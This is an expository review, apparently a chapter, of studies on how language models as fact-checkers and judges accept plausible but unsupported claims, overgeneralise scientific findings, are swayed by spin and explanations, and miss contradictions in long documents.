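The vaccine report gives a health agency's statement about hospital stays among adults over 65. Suppose a summary adds that the agency had studied hospital records. The correct label is neutral, because the report doesn't mention records and the agency might have relied on the manufacturer's figures. The addition is plausible, since an agency would hardly discuss hospital stays without looking at some records, but a checker that answers "supported" has treated a likely detail as something the report established.

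This error differs from attestation bias and belief bias, in which a model is more likely to accept a claim because of what it learned in training. Here the report makes the claim seem plausible, and the model's training data may never have mentioned the agency or the vaccine. Evidence ablation could therefore miss the error. If an evaluator deletes the sentence about hospital stays, the claim about records becomes less plausible. A checker that had wrongly accepted the claim would then probably reject it, just as an accurate checker rejects a supported claim once its evidence is deleted. To find the error, researchers need claims that a source makes likely but doesn't establish, and people to confirm the labels.

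### Accusations, compliments and forecasts

De Santis and colleagues compared people with GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2, both released in 2024, on 30 short English passages. Each model wrote short statements, such as "girl steals", of what a passage stated or implied, then reviewed the implied ones and discarded those it found unsupported. The researchers had 280 people label statements as factual, deducible or wrong. They also used a small classifier, trained on MultiNLI, to label each statement as entailed, neutral or contradicted.

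One passage was "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing." A language model listed the theft as a fact and the classifier called it entailed, but most people marked that inference wrong. As with the agency's statement about the vaccine, the passage leaves open whether the accusation is true. It is easy to accept that the girl stole because that would explain the accusation.

In another passage, Robin knows that Kai badly wants her to like an outfit, and when Kai asks, Robin says she loves it. The language model and the classifier again treated it as fact that Robin loved the outfit. People didn't, presumably because Robin had a reason to be polite.

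The classifier made a similar mistake about the future. From "The man anticipated cold weather on his trip", it inferred that he experienced cold weather. But he only expected it, and the weather might have turned out warm or he might have cancelled the trip. De Santis and colleagues report this error only for the classifier, so it is weak evidence about large language models.

Statements that Mistral Large 2 accepted but people marked wrong made up 2.8% of all statements on passages about social situations and 7.9% on shorter, more factual passages. The prompt told the model not to be "excessively strict", which may be why it accepted some of them. But in preliminary tests, various models were only about 65% accurate at telling whether a passage asserted that an event happened or only mentioned it, for example as an accusation.

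### "Do I believe that?"

Someone can hold a belief, just as they can make an accusation, whether or not it is true. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) used the KaBLE benchmark to test whether models can distinguish whether someone holds a belief from whether it is true. They asked questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, even if X is false. When X was false, the 15 models tested confirmed that the user believed it only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the belief was someone else's.

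A later version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. When users stated a belief, GPT-4o confirmed that they held it 98.2% of the time if the belief was true, but 64.4% of the time if it was false. For DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, the rate fell from over 90% for true beliefs to 14.4% for false ones.

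These are false alarms, because the text establishes the belief and the model denies it. They also depend on outside knowledge, since the model has to know that X is false. KaBLE therefore doesn't show that models accept coherent stories. It does show that models judge the content when the question is about the person, and the same confusion could explain the accusation error. This confusion can make a model accept too much when the content is plausible, as the girl's theft was, and reject a belief that the text plainly reports when the content is false.

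In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) found good evidence for this confusion in ten open models, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family, released in 2026. They used 18 ways of stating a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, but a "no" is easier to defend there because in ordinary English people can't remember something that never happened. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

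The researchers then added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade checking the facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on false claims, averaged over the ten models.

| Wording | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking permitted | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
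| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

One instruction removes much of the error, so the models evidently can answer the question about belief but often answer the question about truth instead. Their written reasoning also suggests this. When they checked the facts in it, they answered correctly for 25.1% of false claims, compared with 75.8% when they didn't.

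Nguyen and Salim also tried reducing the attention that models gave to the words of the claim while answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and hardly reduced the model's ability to recognise the same claims as false. The method clearly worked in only one of the ten models. The study included no closed models, so it doesn't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

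### The answer stays the same and the verdict changes

Coherence can also come from an argument attached to a claim. *Multimodal* models accept images as well as text, and developers use them to judge answers to questions about pictures. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 such judges on GPT-5.4 mini's answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Of these answers, 84 were correct and 96 were incorrect. Each judge saw the picture, the question and the answer, sometimes with an explanation supporting it, and had to accept or reject the answer.

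Only the explanation varied. The "plain" version was an ordinary justification that GPT-5.4 mini wrote after answering. The table shows the percentage of answers that each of six judges rejected, and the average for all 14 judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers, no explanation | Wrong answers, plain explanation | Correct answers, no explanation | Correct answers, plain explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
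| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 67.7 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 | 33.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1 | 38.5 | 22.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 43.8 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.7 | 27.1 | 60.7 | 23.8 |
| Average of 14 judges | 42.4 | 29.7 | 23.3 | 12.6 |

On average, a plain explanation cut the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 points. The step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced with the answer cut it by 13.8 points. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques cut it by 12.5 points, no more than a plain explanation did.

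The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, which raises the question of whether they had become worse at telling right from wrong or simply readier to accept. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *R* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Then

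discriminability = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*)

criterion = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

A lower criterion means that the judge accepts more readily. Using the table's averages in these formulas, we find that the criterion falls from about −0.46 to −0.84, while discriminability goes from about 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures separately for each judge and also found a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discriminability. Most of this shift is not visible in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points because the extra correct answers that the judges accepted largely offset the extra wrong ones.

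Two controls show that the content of the explanation matters. Empty text in the form of an explanation made judges very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. The judges became more lenient only when the explanation supported the answer they were judging.

On a second set of 70 easy questions, the judges' own answers were right 93.2% of the time, but their rejection of wrong answers still fell from 84% to 77% when persuasive arguments came with them. A judge that can't read a medical scan might reasonably give some weight to an explanation, but that reason doesn't apply to questions it can usually answer itself.

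Explanations affected the closed models less overall than the open ones, and two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. The content of the explanations had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some judges can resist them. However, explanations did mislead GPT-5.6 Luna on a separate set of pictures. The task also differs from checking a text, because the judge has to compare words with a picture. The nearest equivalent for citations would be to show a checker the author's argument that the cited paper supports the sentence.

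### People also give way to arguments, but differently

People can be influenced in the same way. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions, each with its correct answer and a wrong one, and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each answer. People and 17 models rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The arguments only described circumstances that would make the answer more or less likely, without adding new evidence about the situation.

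The table shows how much the average rating changed when an argument came with the answer. The first figure in each cell is for questions about social situations, and the second is for general knowledge questions.

| Raters | Wrong answer, argument for it | Correct answer, argument for it | Correct answer, argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.47, +0.45 | −0.26, −0.44 | −1.39, −1.08 |
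| OpenAI models | +0.88, +1.03 | +0.26, +0.25 | −1.70, −1.74 |
| Other models | +0.82, +0.92 | +0.42, +0.31 | −1.09, −1.21 |

Arguments for a wrong answer shifted the models about twice as much as they shifted people. The models tested range from GPT-3.5 to releases from early 2025. OpenAI's models may have favoured text written by GPT-4o, but other companies' models shifted nearly as much.

The middle column is the most surprising, because arguments for a correct answer lowered people's ratings of it and raised the models'. Palta and colleagues suggest that people's ratings fell because speakers don't usually argue for what is obvious, so someone who argues that an answer is plausible seems to imply that it is no more than plausible. The people who rated the answers without arguments had taken part in an earlier study, so a difference between the two groups might explain some of the drop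 in people's ratings.

### Style and accuracy in LLM judges

An answer's style can also make it seem better supported. In 2024, Feuer and colleagues asked four LLM judges, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate chatbots overall and on several criteria. Across the chatbots, the overall score correlated almost perfectly with the style score (0.999), compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

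The researchers then altered one chatbot's answers. Changing an important fact in each lowered the chatbot's score by 13%, while rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error affected only one fact. The high correlation for style also doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, since good chatbots tend to do well on both style and correctness. Still, 13% is a small penalty for a major factual error in every answer.

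In a more recent paper, *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) report that surrounding cues of length and confidence changed judges' choices between identical summaries and the reasons they gave. They also cite an earlier finding that LLM judges penalise expressing uncertainty while people do not. This could be a serious problem for checking, because hedges are often what makes a claim accurate. A judge with this habit would prefer "the vaccine reduces hospital stays" to the agency's "may reduce".

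### Is a likely sentence an entailed one?

A possible cause is the basic training of language models. They learn to predict what comes next in a text, and so learn which sentences go well together. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) examines mathematically whether this also teaches them which sentences follow from which.

They began with an imaginary speaker who says sentences at random from among those she believes. Let *p*(*xy*) be the probability that she says *x* and then *y*. They proved that *x* entails *y* exactly when

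*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*)

If *x* entails *y*, then *y* is true whenever a truthful speaker could have said *x*, so she is as likely to add *y* as to repeat *x*. If *x* does not entail *y*, then in some situation *x* is true and *y* is false. In that situation she can repeat *x* but can't say *y*, so *p*(*xy*) is smaller than *p*(*xx*).

Real speakers try to be informative. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, argued that cooperative speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more. Merrill and colleagues therefore gave their second speaker two aims, to convey information and to avoid effort:

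*p*(*y* after *x*) ∝ exp(information that *y* adds to *x* − cost of saying *y*)

Suppose she has said "I have two cats". Adding "I have a cat" would convey nothing, so only the cost matters. The same is true if she has said "I have a cat" and considers repeating it. This gives a test for entailment that needs only the probabilities of texts:

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*, stop) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*, stop)

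Here "stop" means that the text ends. Each side compares how often speakers go on to say *y* with how often they stop. The two sides are equal if *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself.

Because "One is orange" adds information, speakers say it more often than effort alone would predict, so it fails the test. In this theory, entailed sentences are unlikely to come next, and the sentence that does is often neutral. A checker that treated likely continuations as supported would therefore accept "One is orange", mistaking a coherent story for support.

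The proof assumes a perfect language model. Applying the test by counting sentences would require a corpus of about 10 billion sentences for four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. Real models estimate sentence probabilities instead. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using four collections of entailment problems, including RTE and MultiNLI.

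The probabilities helped identify entailment, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. Entailed sentences tended to be more likely continuations than the others. The pattern was stronger in better language models, and it remained when the researchers compared entailed sentences only with neutral ones. The original test worked better for a few constructions, such as sentences with "and" or "or".

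People repeat themselves more than Grice's speakers would. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that the preceding five sentences entailed. They found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed, while the theory allows at most a few in 100,000. About 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one restaurant reviewer described watery, salty oysters at length and then wrote "Fairly disappointed in the oysters."

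The researchers suggest that an explanation makes the conclusion that follows it easier to take in, so writers are willing to state a conclusion that is already implied. They call this account preliminary, and it doesn't yet predict which constructions will follow the original test.

If the account is right, likelihood is a cue much like word overlap. A model that relied on it would often be right, because natural conclusions often do follow from what precedes them. But it would wrongly accept a sentence that reads like a conclusion and doesn't follow, such as the theft after the accusation. It might also become more lenient after a fluent explanation, as Cai and colleagues' judges did. However, none of these experiments links a checker's verdicts to its next-word probabilities. A direct test would measure the probability a model assigns to each of many neutral claims as the next sentence,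 then check whether it accepts the likelier ones more often.

### When readers infer the same thing

Ordinary readers also go beyond what a text establishes, and in De Santis and colleagues' study, people did so more than the models on social passages. People rejected 7.0% of the statements about those passages, while Mistral Large 2 rejected 22.5%. When asked which of two events came first, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2 said there was no clear order in a third of cases, while people almost always chose an order. People were stricter on the shorter factual passages, where the difference in rejections largely disappeared. These results contradict the claim that models generally accept more than people do.

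A checker can be excused for accepting a coherent story without strict support when its instructions call for reasonable inference and most readers would draw the same inference. For example, a model that rejects every unstated motive is of little use to someone who wants an index of everything a novel implies about its characters. Manning also defended this position in the dispute over how strict entailment should be.

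It doesn't excuse a checker that has to establish strict support. It also doesn't excuse the errors about accusations and compliments, because ordinary readers rejected those claims even under the looser standard. A looser standard doesn't always lead readers to accept more. In Robin's case, readers also went beyond the literal text, but they did so by working out why she might have been polite, which gave them a reason to doubt what she said.

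## Do models stretch conclusions beyond the evidence?

A summary can describe the right study, report the right result and still claim too much. The error is easy to miss because the wording usually changes very little. Suppose a paper contains this invented result: "In a survey of 240 retired teachers, those who walked every day reported sleeping longer than those who did not, and the difference may have been greater in winter." The table shows five ways a claim can go beyond this result.

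| Change | Resulting claim |
|---|---|
| Wider population | Among retired people in general, those who walked every day reported sleeping longer than those who did not. |
| Dropped hedge | Among the teachers surveyed, the difference was greater in winter. |
| Past tense to general present | Retired teachers who walk every day report sleeping longer than those who do not. |
| Correlation to cause | Walking every day made the teachers surveyed sleep longer. |
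| Finding to advice | Retired teachers should walk every day. |

All five claims are neutral. The claim in the general present covers retired teachers who never took part. The causal claim doesn't follow because people who sleep well may have more energy for walking. The advice depends on further facts, such as whether walking is safe for everyone it addresses. A headline such as "Walking improves sleep" combines three of the changes and also presents the teachers' reports as fact.

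### Summaries of scientific papers

The largest study of this habit is by Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models: 4,300 of abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 of full medical articles. Coders marked a text as "generalised" if its conclusions contained at least one of these:

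- a *generic*, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation

According to one abstract's conclusion, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, but omitted the weekly dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

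The next table shows the percentage of generalised summaries for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which were already generalised. The "step-by-step" prompt told the model to work through the problem in steps, and the "accuracy" prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
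| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. This is true of the Llama and Claude families, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. They also conclude that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That is convincing for Claude 2 but not for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its summaries generalised twice as often as the abstracts did, and almost exactly as often as those of ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralise.

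To compare the models with people, they used 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds that a summary was generalised were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20% of the experts' summaries were generalised, for example, that ratio would mean a rate of about 55% for the models. The comparison included no Claude model, and press officers might generalise more than experts who write for other experts.

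The coding also treats mild and serious changes alike. In one published example, a DeepSeek summary changes the abstract's "was associated" to "is associated" when describing the link between surgery and less cancer, but it still names the patients and the comparison group. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether conclusions went beyond the original, not whether the broader conclusions were justified. That is the right standard for strict support, but the percentages don't show how many readers would be misled.

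Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised summary (odds ratio 1.90), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest instead, in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, that a model treats a demand for accuracy as a demand to sound certain, and so drops hedges and conditions. Their abstract presents this as a finding, but they had not yet run the experiment.

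Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, worked better. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower than at 0.7. People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change this setting.

### Research reports by models from 2026

The closest follow-up on current models concerns long reports with citations, not summaries of single papers. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines *smoothing* as drawing a conclusion that some of the evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. In one example, a report said that a type of image model needs far fewer parameters and is less prone to learning its training examples too closely. The cited papers showed these advantages only in particular comparisons, and some showed the opposite.

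One language model searched the cited documents for support for each main conclusion, and another searched for limits and counter-evidence. A judge then scored the conclusion for smoothing from 1 (none) to 5, with 3 or more counted as materially misleading. On one set of research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

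These rates may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more, but the differences between systems are large enough to take seriously. Claude did worse than GPT here, the reverse of most of Peters and Chin-Yee's results, so a model's record on one kind of writing poorly predicts its record on another.

One reason for the smoothing is that the systems opened few of the pages they cited (19% for Luna and 2% for Sonnet 5). For the rest, they relied on search results, which often leave out a paper's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave the two models the full documents, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

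| Model | Original report | Instructions only | Documents only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 26 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 | 44 | 51 | 25 |

So an instruction can help, though the general request for accuracy in 2025 did not. The instruction helped most when the model had the text needed to follow it.

A claim can also go beyond its quotation without going beyond the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer clinical questions and support every claim with an exact quote from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, Opus 5's rate of full support rose to 85.1%. For most of the claims its quotes didn't fully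 support, Opus 5 had therefore quoted too little rather than stretched the conclusion.

### When the source itself overstates

Sometimes the source itself stretches the evidence. Medical researchers use the word *spin* for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for instance by stressing a favourable secondary result when the main one showed no significant benefit. If a claim repeats spin from an abstract's conclusion, a checker that compares the claim only with that conclusion will find that they match.

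Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials. None of the trials had found a significant benefit on its main measure, but all the abstracts had spin. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract to remove the spin. In one, they replaced the conclusion that a treatment was "at least as effective" as its rival with the conclusion that it was not more effective.

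The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. On average, their ratings were 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin. Human experts in the earlier study had shown the same bias, but the difference was only 0.71 points. The spin also carried over when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language. Three models that judged the rewrites rated the treatments 2.47 to 4.32 points higher if the original abstract had spin.

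Part of the shift may be reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes differ in their numbers as well as their wording. In one pair, the version with spin reports a statistically significant result for some of the patients, while the other reports a non-significant result for all of them. A careful reader who saw only the version with spin would also think better of the treatment. But the experts read the same pairs, so these differences can't explain why the models shifted so much more than the experts did.

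Models that could recognise spin were still swayed by it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether an abstract had spin 97% of the time, and the average across models was 67%, but even the models that scored above 80% were more easily swayed than the experts. Telling a model which abstracts had spin reduced the average shift in its ratings to 1.94 points, and asking it to decide whether there was spin before rating the treatment reduced the shift to 1.14.

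The initial shift was smaller (1.99 points) on 150 abstracts from other fields of medicine, perhaps because GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. Correct labels helped again, but a model's own labels did not. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier.

### How sure are models when the evidence is weak?

A model that overstates a finding might at least report low confidence in it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o adjust their confidence as Bayesian epistemology requires. This theory treats the strength of a belief as a probability. If *H* is a belief and *E* a piece of evidence, then

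*P*(*H* | *E*) > *P*(*H*) when *E* supports *H*

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*) when *E* is irrelevant to *H*

The researchers asked questions with good evidence, then weakened the evidence in several ways. *Incomplete* evidence kept about half of the original sentences. *Irrelevant* evidence came from another question. *Coincidental* evidence gave the right answer for a bad reason, such as a guess, a vague memory or, in mathematics, faulty working. The table shows GPT-4o's stated confidence and accuracy, in percent, on science questions and school mathematics problems.

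| Evidence | Science, confidence | Science, correct | Maths, confidence | Maths, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 73.0 | 92.4 | 24.0 |
| Full | 98.6 | 91.5 | 99.1 | 97.0 |
| Incomplete | 94.8 | 82.0 | 96.0 | 77.4 |
| Coincidental | 90.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 54.0 |
| Irrelevant | 86.1 | 70.0 | 89.0 | 19.5 |

Incomplete evidence is the most worrying case. In mathematics, removing half of the explanation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 20 points but its confidence by only 3. This resembles the gap-filling in *InteGround*.

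GPT-4o was less confident when given coincidental evidence, as it should have been. In mathematics, GPT-3.5's stated confidence was barely lower with faulty working (98.8%) than with sound working (99.8%). Irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-4o's confidence, although under the theory it should have had no effect. Lower confidence is the safer direction in which to depart from the theory, but the model also became slightly less accurate.

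The GPT-4o figures come from only 200 questions of each kind, and they measure confidence in an answer rather than in a judgment that a text supports a claim. Still, they suggest that an editor shouldn't take high stated confidence as a sign that the evidence was complete, at least with models of that generation.

### Do checkers notice when a claim has grown?

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on checking. They made small edits to claims and kept the edits that at least two of three annotators said made the claim stronger or broader. Seven language models then graded the original and edited versions for overreach. A model that changed its verdict after every edit would catch all of these, so the researchers set each model's threshold to keep its verdict the same on at least 90% of harmless edits, such as a change of format.

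On average, the judges changed their verdict for only 32% of the edits that should have mattered. The table shows how this varied by type of edit.

| Edit | Verdict changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "most" | 44.5 |
| Extension to another field or setting | 44.5 |
| Removal of the conditions of the finding | 37.9 |
| One observation restated as a general fact | 35.8 |
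| Wider population | 29.9 |
| Added intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5 |
| Removal of a hedge | 21.0 |

Chen and colleagues distinguish a claim's *scope*, or how many situations it covers, from its *strength*, or how firmly it is stated. The judges noticed 38% of the changes in scope and 26% of those in strength. The researchers count removing conditions as a change in strength, which is debatable, because a finding without its conditions covers more situations. Counting it as a change in scope would lower the figure for strength to about 22% and leave scope at 38%. Either way, a judge is especially likely to miss a change in strength, such as "may reduce" becoming "reduces" in the vaccine report.

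All seven judges were small or inexpensive models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9%. Because the results varied so widely, the average is weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger models but doesn't measure stretched conclusions separately. It alters accurate claims about news and encyclopaedia articles in nine ways. One turns a forecast into a fact, changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew". Another replaces a precise term with a broader one, changing "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". Checkers had to label each claim with its type of error or as error-free. GPT-5 averaged 49% across the seven possible answers, GPT-4o 61%, and a small model trained for the task 92%.

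GPT-5's low score is partly due to false alarms, since it recognised only 41% of accurate claims as accurate. The trained model also had an advantage, because its training examples came from the same procedure as the test. On an older benchmark that scored only whether there was an error, the trained model got 77.2% and GPT-5 got 76.5%. Bai and colleagues put one kind of overstatement, forecasts, in the same category as swapped relations, and another, broadened terms, in the same category as swapped names, so their results don't show how often a checker misses either.

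There is little evidence on how well models check for overstatement because researchers have only begun to measure it separately. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) notes that no dedicated metric exists for claims that overstate scope, exclusivity or certainty, and uses indirect measures of certainty instead. *RIGOURATE* (2026) proposes a task that could help address this, in which a system scores how far the wording of a paper's claim exceeds the paper's own evidence.

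None of these studies compares writing and checking in the same model, so it is still unclear whether a model that overstates when it writes also misses overstatement when it checks. The two failures could plausibly share a cause. If a model treats "walking improves sleep" as equivalent to the cautious survey result, it might write the stronger claim in place of the cautious one and also accept the stronger claim when someone else writes it.

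*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. In the study, 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated on five-point scales how widely 18 research conclusions applied and how credible they were. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. Compared with laypeople, psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the generics as applying less widely, while both models rated them as applying more widely. The models also rated the generics as more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek. Both models rated the past-tense versions as applying more widely than laypeople did too, which suggests that the past tense did less to limit the models' interpretations.

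When asked how to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic statement 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. It also read generics broadly. DeepSeek usually preferred "this study suggests", as most people did, yet it read generics even more broadly than ChatGPT-5. A model that words its own conclusions cautiously may therefore still judge someone else's leniently.

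## Why are contradictions missed in long documents?

In most of the experiments so far, the checker received a claim and the text to compare it with. But sometimes an editor has only a document and wants to know whether it contradicts itself. Suppose the health agency publishes a 60-page report on its vaccine. Page 4 says that everyone in the trial was over 65, but a table on page 51 gives results for participants aged 50 to 64. Almost anyone who saw the two passages side by side would notice the conflict. The hard part is finding them, because nobody tells the checker which passages to compare.

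The number of possible comparisons grows quickly. A document with *n* statements contains

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs, so 10 sentences make 45 pairs and 38 sentences make 703. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, searched a local government's personnel policies for contradictions and had 1,755 clauses to compare, which makes 1,539,135 pairs. Some conflicts appear only when a reader combines three statements, and triples multiply even faster. A set of 20 documents contains 190 pairs of documents and 1,140 triples.

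A checker can miss a contradiction because it never compares the two passages, or because it compares them but fails to detect the conflict. It can also report a contradiction where none exists, and many studies combine all three errors in a single score.

### Recognising a conflict in a short text

Short inputs show whether a model can recognise a conflict when there is little to search through. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of relations between invented places, such as one being 5 units east and 2 units north of another. The relations could not all be true. The researchers asked where one place lay relative to another and told the models to answer "INCONSISTENT" if the information was contradictory.

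The table shows how often five models did so. The last column comes from a separate experiment with a consistent map and averages the east–west and north–south error rates.

| Model | Contradictory map flagged (%) | Errors on a consistent map (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.4 | 26 |
| o1-mini | 91.3 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 98.95 | 2 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 usually failed even when the map was consistent. They apparently couldn't combine a long chain of directions, and a model that can't do that can't detect when the chain leads to two different places. OpenAI's two reasoning models could combine the directions and detect the contradictions. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, still missed four in ten contradictions.

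The prompt made the test easier by offering "INCONSISTENT" as an answer, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often models gave that answer when the map was consistent. But o4-mini's result makes it unlikely that recognizing contradictions is the main obstacle for a good reasoning model, at least when the input is short and every statement in it matters.

### Does the checker name the right sentence?

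The best-known test of contradictions within a document is ContraDoc, which Jierui Li, Vipul Raheja and Dhruv Kumar introduced in 2023. It contains 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 with none, and the documents average 37.5 sentences. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) reports that models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on ContraDoc.

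A correct "yes" is of limited use to an editor, who still has to find the conflict among some 700 pairs of sentences. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, therefore concentrated on whether a model also names the inconsistent sentences. Let *E* be the set of sentences that really are inconsistent and *Ê* the set that the model names. The ContraDoc researchers had already used the first of these three scores, and Tan and colleagues added the other two:

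evidence hit = 1 if *Ê* contains every sentence in *E*, otherwise 0

evidence precision = |*E* ∩ *Ê*| / |*Ê*|

evidence recall = |*E* ∩ *Ê*| / |*E*|

The vertical bars stand for the number of sentences in a set. A model that named all 38 sentences of a document would always score a hit, but its precision would be 1/38, or about 3%.

The hit rate also splits neatly into two parts:

hit rate = share of inconsistent documents flagged × hit rate among those flagged

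Suppose a model flags 80% of the inconsistent documents and identifies the right sentence in 60% of those. Its hit rate is then 48%, because it misses 20% of the documents and fails to identify the right sentence in another 32%.

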